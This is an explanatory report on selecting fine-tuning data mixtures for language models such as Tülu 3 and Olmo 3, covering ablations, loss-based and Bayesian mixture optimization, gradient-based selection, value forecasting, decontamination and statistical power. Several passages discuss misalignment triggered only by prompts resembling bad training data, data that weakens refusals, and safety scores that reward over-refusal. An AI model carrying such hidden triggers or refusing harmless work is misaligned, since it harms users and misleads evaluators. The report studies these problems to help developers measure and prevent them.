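Lambert and colleagues began with a Llama 3.1 model trained on their older Tülu 2 mixture and looked for skills in which it lagged behind the best models. For each skill, they trained a specialist model on data chosen only to raise its score on that skill. They used this score to estimate the best that a general model could reach. For example, if a mathematics specialist scored 35 on MATH and the general model scored 25, a better data mixture might raise the general model's score by up to ten points.

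The team then merged the specialists' mixtures and kept adjusting the result by adding or removing datasets and shrinking the largest ones. The average score over twelve tests was 48.3 for the Tülu 2 mixture and 60.1 for the final one. A specialist's score is only a rough ceiling, because data for one skill can help another. In the experiments for Olmo 3's Instruct model, for example, instruction-following data raised the GSM8K score more than mathematics data did.

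The developers of *Olmo 3* instead tested each category of data as an addition to a fixed base mixture of 100,000 examples. For the Think model, they found that each dataset generally helped on at least one test, so they included at least part of every dataset they had tried. This is a lenient standard. They used nine tests, and if a useless dataset raised or lowered each score at random, it would raise at least one of them with probability

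$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9\approx 99.8\%.$$

In two further runs, the team replaced the code data in the base mixture instead of adding to it. With code data from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, the average score fell from 39.2 to 34.5, and the score on the Python test HumanEval fell from 35.4 to 22.6. Only the GPQA score rose, by two points. With the team's own Python dataset, the average fell to 36.9, although the score on one of the two programming tests rose. Both datasets are in the final mixture, and the Python set is its largest source of code. They may have worked better as additions than as replacements, but these runs don't show that.

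The team also used judgement. It removed image requests and excessive greetings from WildChat because the model then seemed to behave better, and it used informal "vibe-test" questions to help choose between finished models.

### Licences, provenance and cost

Developers may reject a dataset for reasons unrelated to its effect on the model, such as its licence. Many public datasets are assembled from older ones, so Lambert and colleagues traced the parts by hand to check their licences. They rejected ShareGPT, removed the part of UltraFeedback that came from it, and decided against HelpSteer2 because some of its prompts also came from ShareGPT. The *Olmo 3* team filtered out examples with unclear or non-commercial licences.

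Available compute limits how many alternatives a developer can test. Training Tülu 3 took 192 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters (32 GPUs for 6 hours) and 3,200 at 70 billion (64 GPUs for 50 hours), so a team can run about 17 experiments on the small model with the compute needed for one on the large model. Long reasoning traces add to the compute needed. For the Think model's preference data, *Olmo 3* reused the prompt mixtures that had worked best in experiments without reasoning, which took less compute.

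### Predicting the loss from the amounts of data

Instead of trying mixtures one by one, a developer can fit a formula to a few small runs and solve it for the best weights. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, model the validation loss, which is the loss on examples held out from training. For domain $i$, such as mathematics or code, they use

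$$L_i\approx C_i\big(N_i+k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training tokens and $N_i$ is the number from domain $i$. The term $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ estimates how many tokens from domain $i$ would have the same effect as all the other data. $E_i$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $C_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as data is added.

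To fit the formula, they train one model on equal amounts of every domain. They then train four more models per domain, changing only that domain's amount to a third, a half, two times or three times its original size. With $K$ domains this takes $4K+1$ runs. Finally, they choose the shares $N_i/N$ that minimize the sum of the predicted losses for the full data budget.

Their constants for Llama 3.2 3B give a small worked example. For general instructions, mathematics and code, $C$ is 1.1562, 0.7512 and 0.9820, and $\beta$ is 0.0510, 0.0430 and 0.0439. The contribution of other domains is tiny with these constants, so it can be left out. If the budget is 20 million tokens, one more token of domain $i$ lowers the predicted loss by

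$$C_i\beta_iN_i^{-\beta_i-1}.$$

With equal shares of 6.67 million tokens, another million tokens would lower the loss by 0.0040 for instructions, 0.0025 for mathematics and 0.0032 for code. It therefore pays to move tokens from mathematics to instructions until the three gains are equal:

| Domain | Equal split | Best split | Gain per extra million tokens at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 6.67 million | 8.13 million | 0.0032 |
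| Mathematics | 6.67 million | 5.16 million | 0.0032 |
| Code | 6.67 million | 6.71 million | 0.0032 |

Adding data to a domain helps less as that domain grows, so the solution uses more than one domain. But the total predicted loss falls only from 5.2517 to 5.2506. According to the fitted formula, many quite different mixtures are almost equally good.

Each domain has five measurements and five unknown constants, so a close fit is only weak evidence that the formula is right. The team also kept the amount of other data fixed while varying one domain, so the runs can determine at most the combined value of $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$, not how that value would grow with a larger budget.

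The predicted weights nevertheless performed almost as well as the best mixture found by search. Li and colleagues trained four models with three data budgets and compared the predicted weights with 21 other mixtures in each case. On average, the predicted weights gave a perplexity (a measure of loss, where lower is better) only 0.66% above that of the best of the 21.

### Lower loss and better behaviour

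The team also applied the method to six categories of Tülu 3. The table shows each category's share of the training tokens for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Category | Original | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Knowledge recall | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| Mathematics | 57.8% | 12.8% |
| Code | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Precise instruction following | 2.1% | 15.6% |
| Safety | 4.7% | 25.3% |

A category's share of tokens can be far from its share of examples. Safety data makes up 11.8% of Tülu 3's examples but less than 5% of the tokens in the original column, and mathematics makes up more than half of those tokens.

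The optimized weights raised the average score on six tests from 61.1 to 63.8. Giving every category the same number of tokens raised it almost as much, to 63.6, but that model had the highest average perplexity of the four versions compared.

The gap between loss and performance is larger for individual skills. The share of instruction-following data rose more than sevenfold, and perplexity on held-out examples of that data improved from 2.167 to 2.056. But the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had to repeat the small dataset many times. The held-out examples came from the same dataset, so the model could have improved at imitating its style without getting better at following instructions.

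On Orca, another instruction collection, the order was reversed. The optimized weights gave the 70-billion-parameter model its lowest average perplexity, 1.643, and an average test score of 54.8. The original weights gave the highest perplexity, 1.668, and the best score, 57.2.

Safety data has the same problem, because loss on a refusal measures how well the model predicts one wording. A model can reduce this loss by learning stock phrases, and a model that declines clearly in its own words can still have a high loss. In the Tülu 3 experiment, perplexity on safety examples even rose slightly, from 2.214 to 2.231, when their share of the tokens increased more than fivefold. The "safety" score among the six tests is the average of TruthfulQA and a toxic language test, so it doesn't show whether the extra refusal data increased over-refusal.

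### Searching with Bayesian optimization

A developer can also optimize test scores directly. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, treat the whole process of training and testing as an unknown function from a mixture to a score. They estimate this function with a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for an untried mixture and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. It assumes that similar mixtures have similar scores. For mixtures $\pi$ and $\pi'$, written as lists of weights, the assumed similarity is

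$$K(\pi,\pi')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\pi-\pi'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

The next mixture to try is the one with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, $y^*$. If the predicted score has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,y-y^*)]=(\mu-y^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-y^*}{\sigma},$$

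where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score is 60. A mixture similar to earlier ones has a predicted score of 60.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unusual one has a predicted score of 59.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Their expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.57, so the developer should try the unusual mixture, although it will probably score lower.

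To test the method, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models 460 times on 256 mixtures of the Tülu 3 datasets, which took about 13,000 GPU-hours. It could then simulate a search by looking up the results of these runs. One version of the method also chooses which size of model to train next, weighing the information expected from a run against the compute it would use. This version chose the smallest model almost every time at first, and larger ones later. It found the best available mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model about twice as fast as a search on that model alone.

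A 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on average when its data mixtures were chosen with a 0.5-billion-parameter model (59.19) than when they were chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model itself (59.35). The difference is smaller than the spread between repeated runs of Tülu 3 at a similar size, so searching with the smaller model, which takes less compute, may have been good enough.

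*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) studied similar methods for pretraining Olmo 3. Models with 1 million parameters ranked mixtures unreliably. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with those of 1-billion-parameter models, while models with at least 15 million parameters exceeded 0.89. The number of small runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains. *Olmix* also limited how often a mixture could repeat scarce data, and a similar limit might have prevented the fall in IFEval that Li and colleagues saw. SFT starts from a trained model, so the model sizes that work in pretraining may not work for SFT.

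Model developers also keep adding and revising datasets, which makes any optimized mixture out of date. *Olmix* describes a way to keep the relative weights of the unaffected datasets and recompute the rest. Over five updates, this gave 95% of the improvement from recomputing all the weights each time, with 74% fewer small training runs.

### Selecting examples by their gradients

LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, selects single examples instead of setting weights for whole datasets. The developer supplies a few examples of a target task, and LESS looks for training examples that would move the model's parameters in a similar direction. It first trains the model briefly on a small sample with LoRA, then compresses the gradients so that they are cheap to store. In its simplest form, the score of example $z$ for a target set $T$ is

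$$s(z)=\frac{\langle g(z),g_T\rangle}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_T\rVert},$$

where $g(z)$ is the compressed gradient of the example and $g_T$ is the average for the target set. Dividing by the lengths keeps examples with unusually large gradients, which are often short ones, from dominating the ranking. Xia and colleagues reported that training on the top 5% could often beat training on everything.

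LESS uses a calculation close to the one He and colleagues used to find harmless examples that weaken refusals, but its target is a skill rather than a harmful answer. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* points out that the ranking can discard useful examples whose benefits the target set doesn't measure. For instance, if the target set contains only mathematics, LESS can discard examples of refusals.

Gradient methods have fared worse than alternatives in later comparisons, though these involved searching for harmful data rather than selecting data for a skill. Rosser and Lee's gradient method removed less misalignment than simpler methods, and Goodfire's required far more resources than its probe.

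### Does anyone optimize for alignment?

All of these methods could include alignment in their objective, but the published experiments mostly optimize loss or benchmark averages. Li and colleagues' method lets a developer weight each domain's loss, so safety could count for more, but it still rewards the model for imitating the reference refusals. The 52 tests in *Olmix* cover mathematics, code and question answering.

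*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* optimizes the average of twelve Tülu 3 tests, including one for safety. But with a simple average, a one-point gain on each of the other eleven tests can offset an 11-point loss on safety. In the search, the mixture with the best average scored near the bottom on HumanEval, and the mixture with the worst average did considerably better than it on several tests. The paper suggests that researchers who care about particular tests, such as those for safety, may need something other than a simple average.

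One alternative is to treat alignment as a limit. A developer could look for the mixture $w$ that solves

$$\max_w A(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(w)\le h,\quad R(w)\le r,$$

where $A$ is the average score on skills, $H$ is the rate of harmful compliance and $R$ is the rate of over-refusal. No gain in mathematics could then pay for a rise in either rate above the limits $h$ and $r$.

Even this approach would miss some problems. A Gaussian process assumes that scores change smoothly with the data mixture, but emergent misalignment may not show up on standard questions until bad examples make up a quarter or more of the data. If misalignment appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data, an optimizer that relies on ordinary tests would accept the mixture.

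### Predicting behaviour before training

It may be possible to predict from the data itself how a model will change. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tested this on Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They measured its values with about 44,000 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. Values related to safety became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

To forecast the changes during DPO, they compared the model's activations on the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$ to each prompt $x$. For a value $v$, the forecast is

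$$\hat\Delta_v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D}u_v^{\top}\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $D$ is the preference dataset, and $u_v$ is a direction obtained from responses that express the value. If the preferred responses lean towards a value more than the rejected ones do, the forecast for that value is high.

The rank correlation between forecast and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from the model becoming less likely to refuse, which affects many values at once. Their method had probably detected this one shift. Knowing before training that refusals will decline is still useful, though much less informative than a forecast of 265 separate values.

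The forecasts also give only a ranking, not the size of each change, and they can get the direction wrong. In one experiment the team used preference data about harmlessness, in which the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. The team thinks this happened because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. A developer who only compares preferred with rejected responses would miss this.

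Goodfire has developed a related method called predictive data debugging. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) describes how Goodfire applied it to Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, to forecast which behaviours training would strengthen. Goodfire then traced a rise in compliance with harmful requests partly to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance. Some of these requests asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story or hypothetical scenario.

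The method doesn't need a list of behaviours to look for, so it can find ones that no one would have written a test for. For example, it also predicted that training would make the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 gives no figures for the accuracy of the forecasts or the effect of the corrections, and it has an interest in showing that its open data is useful.

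Both main results concern preference data. An SFT example has no rejected response to subtract, so a forecast needs another baseline. Sun and colleagues also tried comparing the response in the dataset with the one the model would have written on its own. Using a separate model to compare the meaning of the two texts generally worked better than comparing activations, but it failed on a dataset of buggy code, which looked harmless as text. The comparison may not mean much for a base model, because its natural continuation may not be an answer.

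SFT may also change behaviour in ways that aren't apparent from the dataset's content. Rosser and Lee's model acquired a liberal lean from coding problems alone, which a forecast based on the dataset's topics or opinions would have missed.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Because forecasts are still unreliable, a developer has to train models and compare them, and two runs on the same data can give different results. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The average scores were:

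| Model | Average score in each run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.9, 60.1, 59.8, 59.8, 59.8 | 0.13 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 71.8, 70.0, 72.6 | 1.33 |

If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and a developer trains $n$ models on each of two mixtures, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With one run of each mixture, the standard error is about 0.18 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.9 points at 70 billion. A one-point change is therefore strong evidence of a real effect in the smaller model but almost no evidence of one in the larger. To reduce the standard error to half a point at 70 billion parameters, a developer would need about 14 runs, or 45,000 GPU-hours, per mixture. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the number needed could be much lower or higher.

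Using the best run as the reference also distorts comparisons more at the larger size, where that run scored 1.1 points above the average of the three runs. Scores on individual tests usually vary more than an average over twelve tests, so the range of that average across seeds can't show whether a change on one safety test is real.

A test also needs enough requests to detect small differences between models. Suppose one model complies with 2% of harmful requests and another with 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 3,800 requests for each model. Many safety tests have only a few hundred.

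### Keeping test questions out of the training data

Decontamination means removing training examples that overlap with the tests. Lambert and colleagues searched the training and test prompts for shared sequences of eight tokens. They counted a test question as overlapping with a training example if such sequences covered more than half of the question's tokens. They considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. When a dataset was contaminated with a test used during development, they dropped the whole dataset if the model performed adequately without it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples.

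Decontamination removed the 11.3% of NuminaMath that overlapped with MATH and the 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations that overlapped with the safety tests. The search also caught math problems that differed only in their numbers. The average score fell slightly after decontamination. Overlap may have inflated the earlier score, but losing useful examples could also explain the drop.

Matching can also flag too much. The *Olmo 3* team used the same procedure but ignored common phrases and strings of single mathematical symbols.

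A search for shared text can't detect training data that imitates a test without copying it, such as the persona instructions modelled on IFEval. To check for this, Lambert and colleagues built IFEval-OOD, which has 52 constraints that are not in IFEval, and did not look at its results while developing the model. The table shows how two of their ablations changed scores on familiar and unseen tests.

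| Data removed | Test used in development | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH: 31.5 to 23.5 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 to 23.3 |
| Persona data | IFEval: 72.8 to 53.6 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6 to 18.0 |

The mathematics data taught something that carried over to new problems. The persona data's 19-point benefit on IFEval disappeared completely on other constraints.

Lambert and colleagues had no unseen test for safety. Two of their six safety tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, come from the same projects as much of the safety training data, so the high scores after SFT may partly reflect familiar kinds of prompts. Anthropic saw a gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests after training on scenarios that resembled its blackmail test. A sound evaluation therefore includes safety tests from unrelated sources. It also includes prompts written to resemble the training data,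 in case the model misbehaves only when it sees such prompts.

### Measuring compliance and over-refusal separately

A combined safety score can reward a model for refusing too much. Of the six tests that Lambert and colleagues average, only XSTest and WildJailbreakTest include harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on the other four. It would score 44% on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Its overall safety score would be about 82 or 89, depending on how the two parts of WildJailbreakTest are combined. Either score is higher than the 75.2 that Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B received.

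The combined score can also hide changes in opposite directions. During DPO, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model became less safe mostly on attacks that use elaborate disguises, but its score on XSTest, which tests plain requests, rose from 90.4 to 92.4. A developer who saw only the overall score might add refusals of every kind, when the model mainly needed to improve on disguised requests.

Reporting the two rates separately avoids both problems. The harmless requests should also resemble the harmful ones in form, because a model can answer plain questions and still refuse every harmless role-play.

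### Removing a dataset or replacing it

Removing a dataset also shrinks the mixture and raises the share of the data that remains. Without its 110,983 safety examples, the Tülu 3 mixture is 12% smaller, so training is shorter if the number of passes through the data stays the same. Mathematics rises from 35.6% to 40.4% of the examples. Any change in the model could come from the missing safety examples, the shorter training or the larger share of mathematics.

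To compare the effect of safety data with that of the same amount of general data, a developer can replace the safety data with ordinary instructions, which keeps the dataset the same size. Yoon and colleagues did this when they measured the downsides of English safety data. To test whether the prompts or the responses cause a behaviour, the developer should keep the prompts and get the responses from a different teacher. In Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini, deleting prompts barely affected two traits, but swapping the responses removed them.

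It also helps to test more than one amount, since half of the safety data might work as well with less over-refusal.

A reasonable experiment for one auxiliary dataset would compare four versions of the mixture: one with the full dataset, one with half of it replaced by ordinary examples, one with all of it replaced by ordinary examples, and one with the same prompts but responses from another teacher. Training each version with three seeds takes 12 runs. For a model the size of Tülu 3 8B, these runs use about 2,300 GPU-hours in total, less than a single SFT run of the 70-billion-parameter model.
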